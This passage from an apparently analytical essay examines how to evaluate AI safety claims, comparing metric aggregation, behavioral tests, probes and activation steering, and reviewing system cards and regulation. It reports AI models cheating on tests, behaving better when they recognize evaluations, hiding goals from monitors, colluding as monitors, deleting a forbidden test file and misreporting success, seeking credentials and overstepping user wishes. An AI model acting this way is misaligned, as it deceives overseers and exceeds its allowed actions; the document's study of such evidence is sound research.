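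The Kemeny ranking has a similar justification. Colombo and colleagues note that it is the most likely true order under the Mallows model, in which each metric's ranking is a noisy copy of one true order and becomes exponentially less likely with every pair it reverses. Their simulations also assume a single true order. With 20 systems and 20 tasks, reversing the order on 2 to 5 tasks was enough to ruin the ranking by mean score, while ranking by rank sums within each task and then across tasks withstood reversals on about 10. This is good evidence for using ranks when a few measurements of one property have gone wrong, but little evidence for using them when metrics measure different properties, because then there is no single true order to recover.

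Averaging measures of different properties can hide a failure. Suppose a jailbreak defense is scored on the share of harmful requests it blocks and the share of benign requests it answers. A defense that blocks everything scores 1 on the first measure and 0 on the second, and one that blocks nothing scores the reverse. Both average 0.5, the same as a defense that scores 0.5 on each measure. The harmonic mean is 0 for the first two defenses and 0.5 for the third.

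Averaging more metrics makes a single failure easier to miss. Yang and colleagues average eleven side effects, so a steering method that reduced a model's resistance to jailbreaks from perfect to zero, and did no other harm, would score only 1/11, or 0.09, which is better than A-PSR's 0.12. They also publish the individual results, which anyone choosing a method for a safety purpose should read before the average.

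A total can still be useful when its parts measure different things. Doctors score five signs of a newborn's condition and add them up to get an Apgar score, which helps them decide how urgently the baby needs care. The five signs need not correlate. The weights in such a total express how much each part matters to the decision, so whoever chooses them has to defend them on those grounds and can't claim that averaging removes noise.

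People who use a method for different purposes may also need to weight the metrics differently. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (2026), which applies voting theory to rankings of language models, argues that any large group of users with similar preferences should find a model that suits it near the top. A comparison of unlearning methods could likewise recommend one method for deletion requests and another for removing dangerous knowledge.

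### Testing whether two metrics measure one property

Psychologists have long had the same problem with tests of personality and ability. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, proposed measuring at least two properties, each in at least two ways, and tabulating all the correlations. Two ideas guide how they read the table. Convergent validity means that different ways of measuring the same property agree. Discriminant validity means that measures of different properties do not agree too closely. Their four requirements are:

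- Correlations between different measures of the same property are clearly above zero and reasonably large.
- These correlations are higher than those between measures that share neither the property nor the way of measuring.
- They are also higher than correlations between different properties measured in the same way.
- The properties relate to one another in the same pattern however researchers measure them.

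Tests often fail the third requirement. In data from 1934, schoolchildren rated one another on courtesy, honesty, poise and drive at school, and took a word-association test meant to measure the same traits. The children's ratings of different traits correlated with each other at 0.63 to 0.78, while the two measures of the same trait correlated at only 0.10 to 0.16. The ratings mostly reflected something other than the four separate traits, perhaps how much the children liked one another.

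The unlearning experiment provides enough data for a small table of this kind. The table covers two properties, forgetting and retention, each measured through outputs and through features. Membership inference (outputs) and forget-set CKA (features) measure forgetting, while retain accuracy (outputs) and retain-set CKA (features) measure retention. Retain-set CKA is 0.915 for POUR-P, 0.897 for SSD, 0.891 for POUR-D, 0.819 for SCRUB and 0.786 for Amnesiac. The table gives Kendall's tau for each pair of metrics across the five methods.

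| | Membership inference | Forget-set CKA | Retain accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forget-set CKA | −0.4 | | |
| Retain accuracy | −0.2 | −0.4 | |
| Retain-set CKA | 0.0 | 0.6 | 0.0 |

The two measures of forgetting have a tau of −0.4, and the two measures of retention have a tau of 0. The only positive value, 0.6, is between the two CKA scores, which are meant to measure different properties. If membership inference is scored by closeness to the retrained network's rate, the −0.4 becomes +0.4, still below 0.6. Five methods are too few for a firm conclusion, since unrelated metrics would give a tau of 0.6 or higher 12% of the time. But nothing in these data suggests that membership inference and forget-set CKA are two noisy measures of one property, so there is no statistical reason to average them.

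*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026), a much larger study, found the same pattern in ordinary benchmarks. It compared how 56 benchmarks ranked 53 models. Benchmarks for the same safety concept, such as refusal or bias, often had correlations near or below zero. Sharing a score format, such as multiple choice or grading by a language model, predicted agreement about twice as strongly as sharing a concept did. One popular social bias test produced rankings closer to those of a reasoning test than to those of other bias tests, possibly because models that reason poorly also pick the biased answer.

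Desai and colleagues caution that a weak correlation between two bias benchmarks doesn't prove that either is bad. Bias may have several parts, and a model can do well on one and badly on another, which is also a reason not to average their scores. The same applies to unlearning methods. A team can combine the metrics that agree on each property, set a pass mark for each property, and rank the methods that pass by the property that matters most for the claim it wants to make.

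## What kind of evidence should support a safety claim

The top-ranked method may still be too weak to support the safety claim a developer wants to make. A ranking compares methods on a particular set of tests, whereas a safety claim usually covers everything a model will do after deployment.

### Refuting a claim and supporting it

Suppose a developer claims that its model never explains how to make a nerve agent. One answer with working instructions refutes the claim. No number of refusals can prove it, because the next request might succeed, but refusals do limit how often the model can be failing. If n requests drawn at random from real use all end in refusal, then with 95% confidence the failure rate is below

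1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

After 1,000 refusals the limit is 0.3%, which still allows 3,000 failures in a million requests.

This holds only if the model behaves the same way in tests as in use. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs on a task that tempts models to cheat. The rate fell to 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark. The same line lowered the rate for an earlier model, Fable 5.1, only from 57% to 53%. These results are tentative and come from one environment, but a developer who tested only with that line would have underestimated Fable 5.2's cheating rate about fivefold.

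Some behavior is also too rare for most tests to catch. Automated monitoring found earlier versions of Claude Mythos Preview clearly covering up rule violations in fewer than one in a million coding transcripts, according to Anthropic's April 2026 system card (the safety report a developer publishes about a model). At exactly one in a million, 100,000 typical conversations would have about a 10% chance of containing at least one case. Testers can improve their chances by choosing situations where a cover-up is more likely, but then they can't use the results to estimate how often cover-ups happen in ordinary use.

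A model could in principle exploit this by deliberately misbehaving at a very low rate. Anthropic tested this ability by asking models to take a harmless action 1% of the time. In 4,000 tries with no source of randomness, Mythos Preview and two earlier models never took the action. When the prompt suggested a way to make random choices, Mythos Preview took the action 18 times.

An internal metric can't refute a claim about outputs on its own. A layer can hold information that later layers ignore, so a worrying activation counts against a model only if something links it to what the model does. A clean internal reading, in turn, shows only that one instrument found nothing. How reassuring that is depends on how often the instrument would have found a real problem:

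odds of a problem afterwards = odds beforehand × P(clean reading | problem) / P(clean reading | no problem)

The probe that caught 94% of one model's false denials to enterprise customers had a 2% false positive rate. When it doesn't flag such a denial, the odds that the denial is false are multiplied by 0.06/0.98, which cuts them about sixteenfold. The same probe caught only 2% of the model's false denials to free users. If its false positive rate there was also 2%, the factor is 0.98/0.98, so the absence of a flag provides no evidence that a denial is true.

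### Refusals in ordinary use

A claim that a model refuses harmful requests in ordinary use is a claim about outputs, so behavioral metrics can test it directly. Seth and Sankarapu (2026) criticize behavioral testing in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, but even they rate it as sufficient for setting bounds on bias and robustness and for showing that a capability is present.

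Internal metrics can disagree with the refusal rate without contradicting the claim. A probe may well detect harm in a request the model refuses, since the model has to identify the request as harmful to refuse it. Steering may also make a model comply, as it did with the altered models that passed every static test, but ordinary users can't change activations. An internal warning is still a good reason to test more requests like the one that triggered it.

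The greater danger is that the tests don't resemble real use. Anthropic's staff used early versions of Mythos Preview for their own work before the company understood how recklessly these versions could act. In one incident, the model posted internal technical material publicly against the user's wishes. In another, it was asked to stop a single evaluation and shut down similar evaluations for all users. Anthropic's automated audits had not clearly shown how severe such incidents could be because they were poor at imitating long sessions on networked computers. Anthropic has since added more realistic tests. The harm in both incidents was visible in the model's behavior, so broader behavioral testing was the obvious remedy.

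### Safety after release and fine-tuning

Once a developer releases a model's weights, anyone can fine-tune it or delete the direction it uses to refuse. Refusals from the unmodified model are weak evidence of how a modified version will behave. Intervention tests provide the most direct evidence about the safety claim, because they modify the model as an attacker would.

*Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) lists one such test for outside evaluators, which compares safety metrics before and after fine-tuning. The claim is false if the model becomes dangerous. Otherwise, the result covers only the data, number of steps and settings that the evaluators tried, so a developer should state those along with the claim. For example, others can check the claim that "the model stayed safe after 500 steps on 1,000 harmful examples", though an attacker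 could train for more steps or on more examples.

Fine-tuning can remove refusals from almost any model, but a model without refusals is less dangerous if it doesn't know how to make a nerve agent. To support a claim that the knowledge is gone, evaluators should remove the refusals first and then test what the model knows. As with any relearning test, they need to compare the results with those of a model that never had the knowledge.

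When a static metric and a relearning test disagree, as they did for Amnesiac in the image classifiers, the safety claim should usually rest on the relearning test. Static metrics are more useful for planning attacks, for example by showing that a method has changed only the last layer.

### The absence of a hidden goal

Behavior can refute a claim that a model has no hidden goal, since the model might confess the goal or act on it. Supporting the claim with behavior is harder. Seth and Sankarapu argue that a model that hides a goal during tests leaves the same behavioral record as one that never had the goal. In the odds formula, both models pass with the same probability, so passing doesn't change the odds.

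In *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, FAR.AI's Deception Team (2026) built an example model that uses the word "incidentally" whenever it answers a physics question. When a monitor questions it, the model convincingly denies having this goal unless given a password. The team concludes that a model's outputs may contain no evidence for a monitor to find. But this model's outputs do contain evidence, because anyone who compared its physics answers with another model's would see the word everywhere. The example shows that interrogation can fail. A better example of a goal that no output test can find would be one that the model acts on only after release.

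Several tests make it harder for a model to hide. *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (Apollo Research, 2026) describes one that Apollo ran with OpenAI, editing the reasoning that the model o3 writes before it acts. Removing remarks about being tested raised the rate of covert actions from 13.2% to 24.2%, while inserting such remarks lowered it from 24.5% to 18.6%. The covert-action rate is still a behavioral metric, because the edits changed only text, not activations or weights, but an ordinary customer couldn't have run the experiment. Evaluators can also weaken a model's internal representation of being tested, which is an intervention test, or run a probe on its denials, which gives a static internal metric.

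If a probe flags a model's denial of a hidden goal as a lie but the model behaves well, evaluators should investigate further by looking for inputs on which the model acts on the goal and checking how often the probe flags harmless models. If the model acts on a hidden goal but the probe doesn't flag its denial, the safety claim is still false. The probe may have missed the lie, or the model may not represent its denial as a lie.

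Direct comparisons of auditors with and without internal access are hard to interpret. In an auditing game that Anthropic ran in 2025, the one team that could only query the model failed to find its hidden objective. FAR.AI cites this as evidence for white-box methods, but the team that failed also lacked the training data, which may have mattered as much. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) comes closer to separating the effects of internal access and training data. On an automated auditing benchmark, agents that could read descriptions of a misaligned model's activations beat the baselines, and could succeed without the model's training data.

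### A detector that will catch lies

Some developers may claim only that a detector will catch a model's lies, not that the model is honest. To support this claim, they need to measure the share of lies the detector catches at an acceptable false positive rate, using lies like those the deployed model would tell. The labels for those lies need to come from a source other than the detector.

Real lies by deployed models are hard to collect and label, so researchers use prompted lies or model organisms, which are models trained to lie. Gerard Boxo argues in *No Free Lunch on Pragmatic Interpretability* that these substitutes only postpone the hard work. Simple probes are attractive because researchers can train them without understanding the model, but validating them may require that same understanding. If researchers prompt a model to lie, the probe may detect the prompting rather than the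 lying. If they train it to lie, they need evidence that it does so for the intended reason. They also need to know how the probe scores harmless models, which may differ from the model organism in training method, answer style and answer length.

An example shows why the scores of harmless models matter. Suppose a probe's scores on honest answers follow a normal distribution, its scores on lies follow the same distribution shifted up by three standard deviations, and the developer sets the threshold for 5% false positives. The probe then catches 91% of lies. If fine-tuning shifts every score by the same amount, the AUROC doesn't change, but the error rates at that threshold do. Raising every score by one standard deviation increases the false positive rate to 26%, while lowering every score by one means the probe catches only 64% of lies.

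Comparing answers within one model, as Hollinsworth and colleagues did with their model organisms, removes many of these differences and so addresses part of Boxo's objection. It does not show whether a model that developed a goal by accident would look like one that researchers trained to have it.

A claim that a detector *will* catch lies also has to hold after further training. FAR.AI's team expects ordinary reinforcement learning to teach models to fool text monitors more readily than probes. The team argues that models lose capability if training suppresses the representations they already rely on, and that training puts more pressure on outputs than on activations. This argument is weaker if the developer rewards low probe scores. A developer can test the claim by training a copy of the model under the planned conditions and measuring again how many known lies the detector catches.

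When a probe and a text monitor disagree about an answer, their scores alone can't establish which is wrong. Someone can check the log if the answer claims that "all tests passed", but there may be no log for a claim about the model's own goals, and the disagreement may have to remain unresolved.

### Activation readings in one system card

The Mythos Preview system card reports behavioral tests, static readings and intervention tests of one model. In the behavioral tests, Anthropic found that Mythos Preview was the best-aligned model it had released on essentially every dimension it could measure. Cooperation with misuse had fallen by more than half compared with Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic still judged that Mythos Preview probably posed the greatest alignment-related risk of any model it had released, because it was more capable and people would give it more freedom.

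The model might have behaved well because it recognized the tests. To check, Anthropic used an activation verbalizer, a model trained to describe an activation in words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues train it together with a second model that rebuilds the activation from the description, and reward the pair for accurate rebuilding. The training doesn't directly reward faithful descriptions, and Anthropic warns that the verbalizer's descriptions can contain made-up details.

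The team read the model's activations just before it replied. In 7.6% of the turns in its automated audits, the team found signs that the model thought it was in a test, and in most of those turns the model had not said so. Another 9.4% of turns were ambiguous. The team found such signs in seven of about 2,700 turns of real coding work by Anthropic's staff. About 29% of the audit conversations contained some unspoken awareness of being tested.

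That figure depends on the tool used to measure it. Anthropic also built a probe from prompts that did or didn't describe the situation as a test, but the probe's results were noisy and only weakly correlated with the verbalizer's. Anthropic was more confident in the cases that both tools flagged.

A reading of 29% doesn't show whether awareness changed the model's behavior, so the team tried an intervention test, as it had in Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* the year before. During the audits, it subtracted each of three directions from the activations. These directions were related to testing, monitoring and behaving differently when observed. For controls, it used directions from pairs of unrelated sentences about things like trains arriving and leaving. Weakening the test-related directions moderately increased misaligned behavior, mostly cooperation with misuse. Deception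 hardly rose, and no transcript scored above 4 out of 10 for it.

Anthropic concluded that, given its other evidence, the rate of awareness was low enough for it to have "a reasonably comprehensive understanding" of how the model behaves in unusual situations. It also noted that Mythos Preview misbehaved less with steering than Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did without it. This is weaker evidence against the older models than it seems, because they may have been recognizing tests too. A fair comparison would steer all three models. The steering experiment also used an early version of Mythos Preview, so it is only indirect evidence for the conclusion about the released version.

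Elsewhere in the card, internal tools disagreed. In one training episode, the model deleted a test file it had been told not to modify and reported success without mentioning the deletion. Its text never mentioned grading, but the verbalizer's descriptions did on about 10% of the tokens. A sparse autoencoder showed no feature for grading. Anthropic trusted the verbalizer and suspected that the autoencoder was too small to have learned the feature. That is a reasonable way to treat a null result, and the verbalizer's account is plausible because the prompt had mentioned rewards. But if a team dismisses every null result this way, it can never use one as evidence that a model is safe. Anthropic also didn't test whether internal representations of grading affected what the model did.

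Changing the strength of an alarming feature can also have a surprising effect on behavior. When an early version of the model searched a computer's memory for credentials it hadn't been given, a feature for unsafe and risky code was active. Strengthening that feature reduced the searching because the model more often stopped and refused. Weakening it also reduced the searching, apparently because the idea no longer came up. In another episode, a bug left the model without a tool to delete some files, so it emptied them instead. The workaround was valid, but a feature for guilt and shame was active while the model carried it out. Anthropic didn't count the output as a failure, but worried that training on such episodes could teach the model to ignore restrictions it represents as moral ones.

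In the card, Anthropic used internal readings mainly to find episodes for people to review and to interpret behavior that had already caused concern. It sometimes fixed training problems that the readings revealed, but it never rewarded or penalized the model for the readings themselves, which could have trained it to evade them.

Later system cards have kept the same mixture. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that internal analyses of Mythos 5 showed the model represented some of its reckless actions as transgressive while taking them. The November card for Mythos 5.2 changed the measure of test awareness to count only transcripts in which awareness appeared to shape a concrete choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that this share was 43%, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models, but that the card gives little or no estimate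 of how the choices changed.

Test awareness can make a model look worse than it is, as well as better. Gravity7's *The Evaluative Other*, an essay on AI evaluation, quotes a finding by Google DeepMind researchers that recognizing an artificial scenario doesn't reliably improve a model's behavior. When Gemini treated a scenario as a puzzle or a capability challenge, it took more unethical actions.

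### Whom the evidence has to convince

In September 2026, Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing increased uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. The evidence it cited was behavioral, as Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* would predict.

Redwood Research thinks that to convince people to take a costly step, such as withdrawing a model, evidence has to lead to some behavior that many people can recognize as bad. Suppose a tool accurately reports what a model expects to happen, and it shows that the model expects a proposed action to have terrible consequences. If people can't see how the action would lead to those consequences, even after an explanation, Redwood doubts that they would act on the warning, however well theory and experiments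 supported the tool. It expects the same response to suspicious readings from a deception probe.

Redwood would therefore use internal methods mainly to find such behavior, for instance by searching for an input on which the model does something indefensible. It cautions against too intensive a search, because enough optimization might make almost any model look misaligned. It also suggests using internal evidence in a supporting role when people disagree about why a model did something, such as sabotaging research.

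But persuasive evidence and correct evidence are different things. If a model behaves well because it recognizes tests, a developer who waits for an indefensible output may not see one until after release. Redwood concedes that some bad actions may be too subtle for people to understand even with help, and that a misaligned model could then take them without leaving convincing evidence. One of Redwood's suggestions could solve part of this problem. A developer can commit in advance to a particular response if a particular internal test fails. People then debate whether the test is good enough before they know the result, and nobody has to be persuaded afterwards.

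FAR.AI's team puts more weight on internal evidence because it distrusts monitors that read outputs. It trained a model that judges other models' answers accurately but always passes its own transcripts about bioweapons, which it recognizes without any label. A weaker monitor may be trustworthy but easy to fool. Another of the team's models writes programs that work only on the given test case and adds a dubious justification, and Llama-3.1-8B accepted these programs even when warned to look for this flaw. A linear probe can't collude because it has no goals, and it doesn't have to follow the model's argument.

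These examples show weaknesses in text monitors, but probes have weaknesses too. The team acknowledges that a linear probe can pick out the wrong representation, and that a monitor built on a large language model may generalize better because it starts with broad knowledge of the world. They recommend using both probes and text monitors. They also accept that a model could learn to answer "No" by reflex when asked whether it is misaligned. They expect their argument to hold mainly for strategic deception, where the model has to keep track of the truth to hide it.

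Apollo Research, writing with the auditing organization AVERI, argues that outsiders should have the access they need to check safety claims. It asks for raw chains of thought, activations, fine-tuning access, and versions of the model with fewer safeguards. It also asks that outside evaluators be able to use steering to make a model treat tests as real if the developer does so. This last request is reasonable, because a developer that needed steering to trust its own tests can hardly claim that outsiders can do without it.

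Internal access doesn't settle how to interpret the measurements. Anthropic had full access, and two of its tools for measuring test awareness still agreed only weakly. Apollo's advice to assume that awareness materially affects every test run without internal access goes further than its evidence. Weakening awareness in Mythos Preview only modestly increased some kinds of misaligned behavior and had little effect on others. But outsiders with access could discover disagreements between tools themselves. Tlaie and Farrell describe an arrangement that would let outsiders run any test on a model without copying its weights, which would reduce the risk of theft.

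### What laws ask for

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them for systemic risks, and a code of practice describes how. By Apollo's account, the code asks for evaluations with high scientific and technical rigor, and for ways of drawing out a model's abilities that minimize the chance that it deceives the testers, for example by underperforming on purpose. Developers must also leave a safety margin for the limits of their assessments when judging a risk acceptable. Their in-house evaluators should have adequate access to the model, including its chains of thought and, as appropriate, its activations, gradients and logits.

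As Apollo describes them, none of these provisions requires a particular internal metric or specifies what to conclude if internal and behavioral results conflict. The phrase "as appropriate" leaves much to the developer's judgment. Apollo wants official guidance on what counts as state-of-the-art access, so that outside evaluators get the same standard of access.

Seth and Sankarapu would go further and have legal texts limit what behavioral evidence can be used to establish. They reviewed 21 laws, guidelines and other governance instruments, and argue that many assume someone can verify properties that current tests can't, such as the absence of hidden objectives. They checked only four of the 21, including the EU and California laws, against the primary texts. The accepted evidence in their main table consists of behavioral tests and documents. The problem is therefore largely a mismatch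 between that evidence and the claims it is supposed to support, and legislators could reduce it by asking for weaker claims as well as by giving evaluators more access.

They also propose a pilot. A developer would claim that its model reliably does something in a given setting, such as refusing to help with bioweapons, and an independent verifier would reproduce three results inside a secure computing environment:

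- a linear probe that predicts whether a prompt calls for the behavior, with an AUROC of at least 0.95
- an ablation of the responsible components that changes the refusal rate by at least 1.5 standard deviations
- a comparison showing that the probe's direction or the circuit emerged during safety training

The verifier would publish the outcome whether or not the results held up. Seth and Sankarapu think the first kind of evidence and smaller-scale activation patching are feasible now for models of 7 to 70 billion parameters, but not yet for the largest.

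Anyone can test directly whether a model refuses bioweapons requests, and the pilot excludes claims without a testable behavior. It would therefore gather internal evidence where it is least needed and leave the absence of hidden goals unverified. The AUROC requirement could also mislead, because a score that detects harmful prompts can rank successful jailbreaks below failed ones, as Luo and colleagues found. The other two requirements help, since a probe that only detects a stray word would be unlikely to meet them. Agreement among all three would show how the model refuses, but measuring how often it refuses would still require behavioral tests.

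Seth and Sankarapu consider the strongest objection to their proposal to be that it might replace one kind of weak assurance with another that looks more scientific. They answer that if verifiers can't reliably reproduce the internal evidence, governments should stop asking developers to substantiate such strong claims. They would also change their minds if evaluators began routinely catching hidden objectives before release without using internal evidence.

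Konrad, Adam and colleagues (2026), in *The Open-Box Fallacy*, object to requiring interpretability for any use of AI. Hospitals rely on exams, supervised practice, monitoring, liability and the power to withdraw a license, and don't need a theory of a surgeon's brain. The paper would similarly authorize a model for a particular use if that use meets six requirements: a defined domain, checkable outputs, monitoring, a responsible party, a way for people to appeal, and a procedure for withdrawing permission. Failing any one blocks approval, however strong the others are.

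They accept that inspecting a model's internals is plausibly the most direct way to detect deceptive goals, but deny that it is a sufficient test for deployment. They cite a clinical study with a 53-point gap between how well researchers could detect hazards in a model's activations and how well its outputs dealt with those hazards. The gap shows that information inside a model may not improve its behavior. It also shows that the activations contained warnings missing from the outputs, which is a reason to monitor activations. They argue that internal evidence should be one input among several, and both conclusions fit that position.

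The comparison with surgeons works best when harm is visible and reversible enough for someone to intervene. Monitoring is limited even in medicine. Konrad and colleagues cite a review in which only 62 of 692 US-approved AI devices (9%) had documents describing a prospective study of their performance after release. For a use such as drafting letters, withdrawing permission after a failure may be enough. If a model with a hidden goal could cause irreversible damage the first time it acts, regulators need evidence about that goal before release, and Konrad and colleagues' system would have to refuse permission wherever no adequate check exists.
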